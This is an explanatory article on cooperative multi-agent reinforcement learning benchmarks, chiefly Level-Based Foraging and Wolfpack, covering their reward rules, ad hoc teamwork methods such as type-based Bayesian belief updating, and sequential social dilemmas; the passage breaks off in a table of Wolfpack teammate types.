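# Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack and Cooperative Navigation as benchmarks for cooperative multi-agent learning and ad hoc teamwork

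## What it means to test cooperation with known and unknown teammates

Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack and Cooperative Navigation are small simulated worlds in which several software agents work together. In Level-Based Foraging they gather food that may take several agents to collect, in Wolfpack they hunt moving prey, and in Cooperative Navigation they spread out to cover separate destinations. All three are benchmarks in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. Researchers use them to compare training methods by their scores on the same task.

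Researchers can use the same environment for two different experiments. In the first, they train a whole team together and measure how well that team performs. In the second, they train a single agent and measure how well it performs alongside teammates it has never practised with. A method can do well in the first and badly in the second, so a score on any of these benchmarks is hard to interpret without knowing who the teammates were.

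### Agents, rewards and partial views

An agent controls one body in the simulated world, such as a robot on a grid. At each time step it receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The world then changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often discounted so that a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, with γ between 0 and 1. Training means playing many episodes and adjusting the policy to increase the return.

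The field's standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), uses a foraging grid with three robots to show why several agents might be preferable to one. Each robot has six actions: four moves, collecting, and doing nothing. A single agent controlling all three robots would have to choose from 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations at every step. With a separate agent for each robot, each agent chooses from only six actions, but the agents have to coordinate.

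The usual formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists its parts. For a concrete case, take two robots on a five-by-five grid with one item that neither can lift alone:

- a set of agents (the two robots);
- a set of states and a probability for each starting state (a state records where the robots and the item are, and whether the item is still there);
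- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted;
- one reward function for the whole team (1 when the robots lift the item together, 0 otherwise);
- a set of observations for each agent, and an observation function that gives their probabilities (each robot sees only the cells around it);
- a horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, or a discount factor, or both.

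The common reward makes the problem cooperative. The separate observations make it decentralised, since each robot must act on what it alone has seen.

Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state, which makes memory valuable. Suppose one robot passed the item three steps ago, then left to look for its partner, and now sees only empty cells. If it follows a reactive policy, which chooses from the current observation alone, it cannot distinguish this moment from any other spent among empty cells. A recurrent policy, whose neural network carries a memory from one step to the next, lets the robot return to the item once it has found help. Reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use history, as Amato notes, but they work well when the current observation contains what the agent needs. A task may therefore hide much of its state without requiring memory.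 For this reason, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, warn against treating a high return as proof that agents reason about what they cannot see.

An agent's belief is its estimate, based on its history, of what it cannot see. A lone agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible state, and the agent updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation. An agent with teammates must also estimate what they have seen and how they will act on it. Calculating this exactly requires knowing the teammates' policies, which an agent does not know when its teammates are unfamiliar.

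Finding the best team is very hard even when the designer controls every policy. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem is hard for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents. A count similar to Amato's shows how quickly the number of policies grows. An agent with six actions, two possible observations and three steps to play can face seven histories, and a policy must include an action for each. That makes 6^7 = 279,936 policies for one agent and about 78 billion policy pairs for two. Practical methods therefore approximate, and researchers run benchmark experiments largely because they cannot tell from theory which approximation will work best.

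### Training the whole team

In joint training, all members of a team learn together and are later tested with the same teammates. Methods differ in how much the agents may share. At one extreme, a central controller observes everything and directs every agent, both during training and afterwards; at the other, each agent learns alone from its own observations. The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies between the two. During training in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information available there, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

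This arrangement removes the need for communication during play, but it leaves the agents adapted to one another. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid colliding. A team trained together will settle on swerving left or swerving right, and either works. But robots paired from separate training runs crash half the time. The original team's score would not reveal this problem, because its members all follow the same convention.

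The right measure depends on the use. The jointly trained team's return is suitable when one firm supplies every robot in a warehouse and can retrain them all at once, but not once a robot from another maker arrives.

### Joining a team of strangers

The second problem, ad hoc teamwork, is to make one agent cooperate well with teammates it does not control and has not practised with. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) presented it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several passers-by rush over with the same goal, but nobody knows who has a phone or medical training, and they do not all speak the same language.

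The agent under training is the learner. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, identify three assumptions that mark the problem off from its neighbours:

1. No prior coordination. The learner cannot train with its teammates or agree on roles with them beforehand, though it may bring general knowledge of how such teammates tend to behave.
2. No control over teammates. The learner can influence what they do through its own actions, and they may themselves adapt to it, but it cannot rewrite how they decide or learn.
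3. A shared goal. Teammates may have extra goals of their own, such as a footballer's bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to keep score. Their procedure compares two candidate agents over a pool of possible teammates, each of whom belongs to at least one team that can do the job to a minimum standard. Each round runs as follows:

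1. Draw a task, for instance a foraging grid with a particular layout.
2. Draw from the pool a team that meets the minimum standard on average.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task and record the score.
5. Put the second candidate in the same place, run the same task and record that score.

After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Both candidates join the same depleted team on the same task, so neither benefits from easier teammates. The result applies only to that pool of teammates and that range of tasks, and a pool of near-identical teammates would make the test lenient. Stone and colleagues also observed that one agent can reach the minimum standard alone in some domains, such as foraging, where teammates are "helpful but not essential". In such a domain, a candidate can win by doing the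 task well while ignoring its teammates.

Current evaluations still use substitution but differ in detail from the 2010 procedure, which lets candidates know the pool of teammates in advance, though not whom they will meet in a given round. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, follows the now usual practice of training the learner with one set of teammates and testing it with another. The basic score is the learner's average return over the test set. This average can mislead because a low return may reflect either a poor learner or a weak teammate. The library therefore divides each return by that of the best response, the policy that earns the highest return with those teammates. A return of 0.3 scores 0.6 if the best response earns 0.5, and 1 if the best response also earns 0.3.

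Nobody can compute exact best responses in large tasks, so the library's developers mostly estimated them by training a separate agent with each teammate. Some of the learners they later tested beat those estimates, and the developers had to raise the denominators of the normalised scores. The accuracy of a normalised score therefore depends on how good the search for a best response was.

In a Level-Based Foraging experiment in *NestRL* (2026), success rates varied widely with the kind of partner. Learners trained by established methods succeeded in 93 to 95% of episodes with partners that followed fixed policies. With new partners that also adapted to the learners' behaviour, the best of these methods fell to 58% and the worst to 38%. Because these partners were both unfamiliar and adaptive, the drop does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone. A learner that had trained with other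 adaptive partners still reached 86% with the new ones, which suggests that the partners' adaptation caused much of the drop.

### Teammate types and open teams

A learner that cannot practise with its teammates can still start with hypotheses about how they behave. A teammate's type, which is hidden from the learner, describes how that teammate chooses its actions. Many methods start from a list of candidate types and assume that each new teammate fits one of them. The types may be programs written by experts, policies produced by reinforcement learning, or models of recorded behaviour. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that drew its types from the coursework of a large class.

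During play, the learner updates its belief about each teammate's type from the actions it observes, usually by Bayes' rule. Suppose a foraging teammate either heads for the nearest food or waits for a partner to lead, and the learner initially gives each type a probability of 0.5. The first type would step towards the nearest food with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.3. After one such step, the learner's belief in the first type rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and after a second to 0.9. It can then choose the action that suits that type of teammate. However, a teammate unlike any type on the learner's list will still look like one of them, and the learner may grow confident in a wrong type. More recent methods replace the list with a neural network that condenses a teammate's observed behaviour into a string of numbers. These methods are less restricted, but they still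 depend on the variety of teammates met in training.

Most of this work assumes a team of fixed size, but in an open team, members can enter and leave during an episode. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) describe two resulting difficulties. The learner's input changes length as teammates come and go, which many standard neural networks cannot handle. The learner's best role may also change with the team, so it has to adapt quickly. Partial observability makes both difficulties worse, because a teammate the learner cannot see may have left or may still be present and affecting the learner's return.

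### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is a related problem that often shares benchmarks, and sometimes methods, with ad hoc teamwork. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers who each build an agent for the same cooperative game. The designers may agree on a learning rule, but each uses it independently to train a complete team, without sharing such things as random seeds. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out this sequence step by step. The test, known as cross-play, combines agents from different designers' teams. The goal is to find a learning rule that makes these mixed teams succeed.

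Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between known and unknown teammates with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without conferring. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose differently, they score nothing. A pair trained together will settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 every time. When players from two separately trained pairs play together, they match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers from one another, so a good rule for independent designers is to choose the tenth, which guarantees 0.9 if both follow the rule.

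If an ad hoc learner joins a population of those jointly trained agents, each teammate will always pull the same one of the nine better levers. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the learner's best policy is then to guess among the nine, and that it would get no reward for pulling the tenth, the ideal choice for zero-shot coordination, because no teammate pulls it. The problem also arises beyond toy games. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), methods built for zero-shot coordination avoid specialised conventions and so fail with teammates who rely on them.

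Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues put more weight on time, since an ad hoc learner can usually study its teammates during play, whereas their agents meet only once, with finished policies. The origin of the partners matters more for interpreting a benchmark score than the label does. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partners were also prepared to work with strangers, while ad hoc teamwork does not.

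### Why researchers use small grids

None of these questions requires a grid world, and Cooperative Navigation also has a version in which particles move over a continuous plane. Small grids remain popular for practical reasons, most obviously speed. Results in reinforcement learning vary with the random seed and the algorithm's settings, so a fair comparison needs many repeated runs. On a seven-by-seven foraging grid, the *JaxAHT* library completed one three-million-step training run of a standard ad hoc method in 8 minutes 22 seconds on a single graphics processor, while an older implementation took about 40 minutes. For 300 seeds, *JaxAHT* took 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older implementation. The full version of the card game Hanabi, by contrast, typically needs around a billion steps of training, and *JaxAHT* left it out of its main comparison because tuning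 every method on it would have taken too much computation.

Researchers can also adjust one source of difficulty at a time. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview by a research group at Edinburgh, uses "task" to mean one configuration of an environment. In Level-Based Foraging, the configuration includes the grid size, the number of agents and items, and whether collecting an item always takes the whole team. A single setting restricts each agent's view from the entire map to a five-by-five square around it, so researchers can run otherwise identical tasks with and without partial observability and attribute any difference in results to the restricted view.

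Failures are easy to inspect as well. In the textbook's foraging example, the entire state consists of the robots' positions, the items' positions and a yes-or-no entry for whether each item remains. A researcher can replay a failed episode and see, for example, that two agents stood beside different items, each waiting for the other. This simplicity also limits the conclusions the results can support, and *JaxAHT* calls for environments with richer states, continuous control and more complex roles.

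## Level-Based Foraging: collecting food that may need several agents

Level-Based Foraging takes place on a rectangular grid in which each cell holds an agent, an item of food, or nothing. Each agent has a level, which is its strength, and each food item has a level, which is the strength needed to collect it. At each step an agent chooses one of six actions: move north, south, west or east, load, or do nothing. An agent that tries to move off the grid or into an occupied cell stays where it is.

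To collect a food, one or more agents must stand next to it and load at the same step, and their levels must add up to at least the food's level:

sum of the loading agents' levels ≥ level of the food

If the condition holds, the food disappears and the loaders earn a reward. If it does not, nothing changes and they can try again. An episode ends when all the food is gone or the steps run out. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020), the first work to use the current implementation, limited episodes to 25 steps.

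### Reading a task name

Researchers identify each configuration by a short code. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), 10x10-3p-3f-2s means a ten-by-ten grid with three agents ("players"), three foods and a sight range of two cells, which gives each agent a five-by-five view. Without the "2s", each agent sees the whole grid.

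An observation is a list of triplets, one for each food and each agent, giving two coordinates and a level. With three foods and three agents, that makes 18 numbers. If an agent or a food is out of sight, its triplet becomes (−1, −1, 0). A collected food gets the same triplet, so an agent with a restricted view cannot tell from its current observation whether a missing food has been collected or is out of sight.

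A final "c" or "coop" marks the cooperative-only setting, in which every food requires the whole team. Christianos and colleagues achieved this by setting each food's level to the sum of all the agents' levels, so with agents of levels 1 and 2, every food would have level 3. Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any of their algorithms to learn this setting with three or more agents. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the suffix slightly differently, setting the food's level to the sum of the three lowest agent levels, so a team of six can leave some members free.

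### Who can load what, and who gets paid

For example, suppose there are two agents, Ann with level 1 and Bob with level 2, and two foods with levels 1 and 3. Either agent can load the level-1 food alone, but they can only load the level-3 food together, since their levels add up to exactly 3.

In the current version, the reward to agent *i* for helping to load a food is

r_i = (food's level × level of *i*) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loaders' levels)

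The food levels sum to 4. If Ann loads the small food alone, she earns (1 × 1) / (4 × 1) = 0.25. If she and Bob load the large food together, Ann earns (3 × 1) / (4 × 3) = 0.25 and Bob earns (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. These three rewards add up to 1, as undiscounted rewards always do once a team has collected all the food. A team's total is therefore the share of the food it collected, weighted by level.

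The code in Ecosyste.ms' *Level-based Foraging (LBF)*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives the same figures. It multiplies the food's level by the agent's level, so the stronger agent gets the larger share. The accompanying text instead describes the reward as the food's level "divided by" the agent's contribution, which would give the weaker agent more.

The original task paid agents differently. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, the full report of work they first presented in 2013, gave every successful loader the food's whole level. At all other times an agent received −0.01, which encouraged it to hurry. The two rules reward the same events as follows:

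| Event | Current rule: Ann, Bob | 2013 rule: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann loads the small food alone | 0.25, 0 | 1, −0.01 |
| Bob loads the small food alone | 0, 0.25 | −0.01, 1 |
| Both load the small food | 0.08, 0.17 | 1, 1 |
| Both load the large food | 0.25, 0.5 | 3, 3 |

Under the 2013 rule, a second loader does not reduce the first loader's reward, but under the current rule, Ann loses two thirds of her reward when Bob unnecessarily helps her load the small food.

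### Why agents compete as well as cooperate

With individual rewards, Ann and Bob need each other for the large food but are rivals for the small one. Their rivalry can also slow the team down. Suppose Ann is waiting beside the large food and will head for the small one as soon as the large one is gone. Bob has two options:

- He joins Ann first. They load the large food at step 2, and Ann, who is closer, loads the small food at step 5.
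- He takes the small food first, at step 4, and walks back to load the large food with Ann at step 9.

With a discount factor of 0.99, Bob's return is 0.49 if he joins Ann first and 0.70 if he makes her wait. The team's combined return is 0.97 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. Bob will therefore make Ann wait if he maximises his own return, but not if he maximises the team's.

An agent's share of the reward also depends on who helps it. If a level-2 agent needs help with a level-3 food, it keeps two thirds of the reward when a level-1 agent helps but only two fifths when a level-3 agent does. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, the developers' introduction, describes choosing whom to cooperate with as one of the strategic decisions that arise with three or more agents.

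Christianos and colleagues observed that when one agent learned faster than the others during training, it increasingly chose food it could load alone, because its teammates were still wandering. This was sensible given unhelpful partners, but it gave the slower agents fewer chances to learn how to load food together.

A shared reward removes the conflict. If each agent receives the sum of the individual rewards, a small food is worth 0.25 to both Ann and Bob no matter who loads it, and Bob does best by joining Ann first. Papoudakis and colleagues used shared rewards throughout their comparison, so their tasks fit the Dec-POMDP model. Some work still uses individual rewards. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two agents compete for five foods on a nine-by-nine grid and cooperate only on foods above their own level.

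A shared reward is also separate from the cooperative-only setting, which changes the food's levels but not the reward rule. In the original code, the option "force_coop" makes every food require joint loading, but in the reimplementation documented in POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, the option of the same name makes the agents share rewards.

### The original experiment: guessing a teammate's type

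Albrecht and Ramamoorthy built the task to test an agent for what is now called ad hoc teamwork. Their agent starts with a list of candidate types. They named the method Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), after John Harsanyi's theory of games with hidden information and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead.

At each step HBA first updates its belief about each teammate by Bayes' rule. If *H* is the history so far and θ is a type, then

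Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

Here P(θ) is the initial belief that the teammate is of type θ, and the sum in the denominator runs over every type on the list. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities that type θ gives to each action the teammate took. For each of its own possible actions, HBA predicts what each type of teammate would do, weights those predictions by its beliefs, and estimates the long-term payoff, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

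If a teammate's true type is on the list and never changes, and the type always learns the same thing from the same history, this procedure is optimal in theory. Real teammates may break these conditions, which causes problems because the likelihood is a product. For example, if a type always walks to the nearest food, one step in another direction has probability zero under that type. The whole product then becomes zero and stays there, even if the teammate goes to the nearest food for the next fifty steps.

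Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore tried a second version of the update, which replaces the product with a weighted sum. The sum gives the most weight to recent actions and ignores those more than ten steps old. A type that the agent has ruled out can then regain its probability within a few steps.

The experiments used four scripted behaviours, each with a limited or unlimited radius of sight:

- H1 goes to the closest visible food.
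- H2 goes to the visible food closest to the centre of all visible players.
- H3 goes to the closest visible food that it can load alone.
- H4 goes to the food closest to all visible players, among those that their combined levels, including its own, are sufficient to load.

All four try to load once they are next to a food, and walk in a random direction if they see none. Their differences matter to a partner. If Ann follows H1 and the large food is nearest to her, she will go there and keep trying to load until Bob arrives. If she follows H3, she will not head for the large food, and Bob may wait beside it in vain. Later papers, including *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), reused these scripts as teammates. The labels do not always refer to the same scripts. In POSGGym, for example, H4 goes to the compatible food furthest from the centre of the players.

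Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured flexibility and efficiency over 1,000 games per condition. Flexibility was the share of games in which the players collected all the food within 1,000 steps, and efficiency was the agent's average payoff per step in those games. The agent saw the whole grid, including every player's level and actions, and could plan with a simulator of the game.

The first tests used an eight-by-eight grid with one teammate and five foods. In one test, the teammate switched among H1 to H4 every 10 to 20 steps. The weighted-sum version was significantly more efficient than the ordinary update and matched a version that always received the teammate's current type. In another, the teammate kept one behaviour but saw only three, five or seven cells, while every hypothesis on the agent's list assumed unlimited sight. The weighted sum again did better. The agent completed every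 game in both tests whichever update it used, so the choice affected only how quickly it earned its payoff.

The hardest test had two teammates and eight foods on a ten-by-ten grid. Each teammate followed either one of H1 to H4 with limited sight or one of two learning algorithms, JAL and CJAL, which predict other players' actions from the frequencies of their past actions. Each teammate also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed type at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's only hypotheses were H1 to H4 with unlimited sight, so none was exactly right.

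HBA completed 83% of the games. Three learning algorithms, JAL, CJAL and WoLF-PHC, completed between 73% and 75% when they replaced it in the same games. HBA was also more than twice as efficient as them when it used the ordinary update, and more than three times as efficient when it used the weighted sum.

These figures show the value of good initial guesses more than an ability to understand arbitrary unfamiliar teammates. HBA's hypotheses were wrong about how far its teammates could see, but right about the rules that many of them followed. The learning teammates had also learned to forage much as H1 and H3 do, without regard for other players, so HBA often identified them as H1 or H3.

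The researchers could not compute the best possible play, so they asked six people to play all 1,000 games over seven days. The players completed every game, and the best player was more efficient than even the version of HBA that knew its teammates' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's much greater ability to plan. An agent that knows how its teammates behave therefore still faces a hard planning problem in this task.

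### Estimating what a teammate can do

A type in the 2013 method is a fixed rule, but many behaviours have adjustable parameters, such as how far an agent can see. Listing every combination of settings as a separate type soon becomes unmanageable. Four types with three parameters and ten settings each would need 4 × 10³ = 4,000 entries. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, instead kept a short list of types and estimated the parameters of each one during play.

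They changed the foraging task so that three properties of a teammate were hidden:

- its skill level, now a number between 0 and 1;
- its view radius, from a tenth of the grid's diagonal up to the full diagonal;
- its view angle, from 36 degrees to a full circle.

The learner saw the whole grid and every action. The team earned a reward of 1 for each item it collected, whatever its level, and a discount factor of 0.95 favoured collecting items sooner.

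The teammates were of four types, two leaders and two followers. The first leader went to the furthest item it could see. The second went to the highest-level item below its own level, or to the highest-level item of all if none was below. Each follower picked another agent and went to the item it thought a leader in that agent's position would choose. One picked the furthest visible agent and treated it as the first type of leader. The other preferred an agent stronger than itself and treated it as the second type. Albrecht and Stone had these types pick the furthest targets because a teammate that goes to the nearest item behaves the same whether it can see five cells or fifteen, so a learner could overestimate its sight without doing any worse.

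After each step, the learner chose one or more types and revised its parameter estimates for them. It then updated its belief in every type according to how well that type, with its current estimates, predicted the teammate's last action. Finally, it planned its own move by simulating several hundred possible futures. Albrecht and Stone compared three ways of revising the estimates:

1. Gradient ascent nudges each estimate in the direction that makes the latest action more probable, and keeps no record of earlier actions.
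2. Approximate Bayesian updating keeps a probability distribution over each parameter's values and revises it after every action.
3. Global optimisation searches for the combination of values that best explains all the teammate's actions so far.

They ran 500 games in each of two worlds. The smaller was a 10×10 grid with one teammate, five items and a limit of 100 steps. The larger was 15×15, with two teammates, ten items and a limit of 150 steps. For comparison, one learner had the correct parameters for each teammate's true type, though it still had to work out which type each teammate was. Another kept random parameters throughout.

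| Learner | Games completed, small world | Games completed, large world | Final belief in the true type, small world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parameters | 98% | 79% | 0.975 |
| Random parameters | 71% | 41% | 0.314 |

The learner began with a belief of 0.25 in each of the four types, so with random parameters it had learned almost nothing about the true one on average. Yet by the end of a game, it typically gave more than 90% probability to a single type, often the wrong one. When both learners completed a game, they took similar numbers of steps. The wrong parameters prevented the learner from completing games by trapping it in a loop, in which it kept acting on a false prediction and never discovered the error, so more time would not have helped in most of these games.

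Two of the three estimation methods improved the learner's final belief in the true type, but it stayed well below 1. It was 0.313 with gradient ascent, no better than with random parameters, and 0.401 with Bayesian updating. Global optimisation reached 0.482 when it tried 10 combinations of values per update and 0.574 when it tried 50. It also had the best completion rates, which approached those of the learner with correct parameters as the number of combinations grew. However, each update for one type took about a second with 10 combinations, compared with 0.05 seconds for Bayesian updating. Albrecht and Stone saved time by revising only one type per step, which worked about as well as revising all four and took a quarter of the computation.

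Bayesian updating had a smaller average error in the individual parameters than global optimisation, but it completed fewer games. It treated each parameter separately, although a single action may have several explanations. For example, a teammate may walk past an item because its view is too short or too narrow. Global optimisation more often found the right combination of parameters, which the learner needed to predict where its teammate would go next.

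In 2020 Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and Soriano Marcolino reported that their method estimated both types and parameters with lower error than earlier methods and improved task completion. Its successor, described in *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution*, also handles partial observability.

### What the task demands of an agent

Agents mainly need to choose a target that suits the team, considering both distance and level. Choosing a high-level food brings a reward only if enough partners choose it too. The choice of target matters less when many foods have levels low enough for one agent to collect alone. The cooperative-only setting prevents agents from foraging alone, at least in a team of two.

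The agents must also load at the same step, which is much harder for untrained agents than for competent ones. If two agents beside the same food choose among the six actions at random, the probability that both load at a given step is 1/36. For three agents it is 1/216, and most of their other choices move them away from the food. Rewards are therefore rare early in training, which helps explain why Papoudakis and colleagues' algorithms failed on cooperative-only tasks with three agents. But the current reward rule does not penalize failed attempts, so an agent that has reached its food can load at every step until help arrives, as the scripted teammates do. Once agents learn to do this, precise timing no longer matters, and the remaining difficulty is arriving at the same food.

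To do that without communication, an agent has to infer its partner's target from the partner's movements. How much it must infer about the partner's ability depends on the version. Albrecht and Stone hid the partner's skill and sight, and wrong estimates of them ruined many games. In the current version, an agent observes the level of every agent it can see. With a sight range of two cells, it can't observe the position or level of a partner three or more cells away.

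## Wolfpack: hunting a moving prey together

Unlike the food in Level-Based Foraging, the prey in Wolfpack runs away, so the hunters must track both the prey and each other. Wolfpack refers to two different games. In the original, a wolf can hunt alone for a smaller reward, which lets researchers study when agents choose to cooperate. In a later version for ad hoc teamwork, a lone hunter cannot capture prey, and the challenge is to coordinate with unfamiliar teammates.

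### The 2017 game

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced Wolfpack in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two wolves chase one prey across a grid, and either wolf captures it by touching it. If the other wolf is within a set distance at that moment, called the capture radius, both wolves earn r_team. Otherwise, the wolf that touched the prey earns a smaller reward, r_lone. The team reward is larger because two wolves can defend the carcass from scavengers, which may steal it from a lone wolf.

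Each wolf sees a rectangle that extends 15 squares ahead of it and 10 to each side. It cannot see behind itself, so it can lose sight of its partner by turning around. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Each wolf learned separately with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of every action from the current observation. Each pursued its own reward and treated the other as part of the environment. Their policies were reactive, so a wolf that lost sight of its partner had no memory of where the partner had been.

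The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves inside the radius at a capture, which runs from 1 to 2. It rose when they increased the group bonus (r_team / r_lone) or widened the radius. The effect of the bonus is clearer evidence that behaviour changed, because a wider radius also includes wolves that happen to be nearby.

Two ways of cooperating emerged. In some cases, the wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it. Either strategy works if both wolves follow it, but a wolf waiting beside the prey gains nothing from a partner that is searching for it elsewhere.

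### Reading a payoff matrix from a hunt

Leibo and colleagues wanted to know whether Wolfpack is a social dilemma, a situation in which what is best for each player conflicts with what is best for all. In the classic form, two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe the game:

- R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate;
- P, the payoff each gets when both defect;
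- S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector;
- T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is also at least one reason to defect. One possible reason is greed (T > R), when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it. The other is fear (P > S), when defecting is the safer choice against a defector. The three standard dilemmas differ in which reasons they contain, as these example payoffs from Leibo and colleagues show:

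| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |

No single action in Wolfpack counts as cooperating. A wolf cooperates through its behaviour over many steps, so the researchers treated whole policies as the choices:

1. They trained wolves under different group bonuses and capture radii.
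2. They classed the policies that came from large bonuses and radii as cooperators, and those that came from small ones as defectors.
3. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players and played every pairing in a game with a given bonus and radius.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a payoff matrix and repeated the draw until the averages settled.

Suppose two cooperators average 30 points each, two defectors average 12 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator averages 8 and the defector 20. This hunt is a Stag Hunt because fear is present (12 is more than 8) but greed is not (20 is less than 30). If the defector in a mixed pair averaged 35 instead, the hunt would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

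A game whose policies produce such a matrix is a sequential social dilemma. Wolfpack produced all three standard dilemmas, depending on the bonus and radius. Fear arises because a wolf that waits for a partner who never comes makes fewer captures. Greed probably arises because a lone hunter spends no time waiting but still earns r_team whenever a more patient wolf is within range.

One weakness of the method is that it labels policies by their training conditions. A policy trained with a large bonus counts as a cooperator even if it often hunted alone, so the matrix compares policies from two kinds of training more directly than it compares two kinds of behavior.

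Researchers still use this definition of a dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents with unequal rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses it to study how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation.

### Why larger networks hunted together more

Leibo and colleagues also compared two network sizes for the learning agents, and the wolves with larger networks made fewer lone captures. Their explanation is that pack hunting is harder to learn than hunting alone, because a wolf must not only chase the prey but also take account of whether its partner is close enough. A larger network has more capacity to learn this.

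Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering, a companion game in which two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other by firing a beam. This helps rule out a general tendency for larger networks to make agents more cooperative. As in Wolfpack, the behaviour that was harder to learn became more common, since hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples peacefully. Gathering's payoff matrices were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas, which Wolfpack also produced, so the matrices alone would not have predicted the opposite effects of network size.

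Wolves that trained on a larger store of past experience also defected less, which the researchers attribute to having more opportunity to learn joint hunting. Skill was not the only influence, since wolves that gave more weight to future rewards made more lone captures.

If the wolves often capture prey alone, they may therefore have learned that hunting alone yields more reward, or they may not have learned how to hunt together. The reward alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

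### The ad hoc teamwork version

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* turned Wolfpack into a test for a single learner. The hunters move on a 10×10 grid for 200 steps, and each can step in four directions or stay still. They see the whole grid. To capture a prey, at least two hunters must stand next to it at the same time. The rewards are:

- Every hunter in the capturing pack earns twice the size of the pack, which is 4 each for two hunters and 6 each for three.
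- A hunter loses 0.5 if it stands next to a prey while no teammate is beside that prey.

An extra hunter thus increases everyone's reward, unlike in Level-Based Foraging, where an unnecessary helper reduces the others' share. A hunter that waits alone beside a prey for eight steps loses as much in penalties as it would gain from a two-hunter capture, but it can wait for a partner two cells away without penalty.

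The researchers trained two prey to escape four learning hunters, penalizing the prey by 1 for each capture. They then discarded the hunters and kept the prey. Captured prey return to the grid, so a team can keep hunting until the episode ends.

The learner's teammates come from nine types:

| Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses each action at random |
| Greedy | Goes to the closest cell beside the nearest prey, moving first along the axis with further to go |
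| Greedy probabilistic | Has the same destination, but chooses the axis partly by chance |
| Teammate-aware | Ranks the hunters by their distance from the prey they are after, assumes that all follow this same rule, and plans a path that avoids those ranked above it |
| Imitator | Uses a neural network that copies the teammate-aware type |
| Reinforcement learner | Uses a network that learned to control a whole team, but moves only one hunter |
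| Three waiting types | Follow the greedy, greedy probabilistic or teammate-aware rule, but hold off near the prey until another hunter is close |

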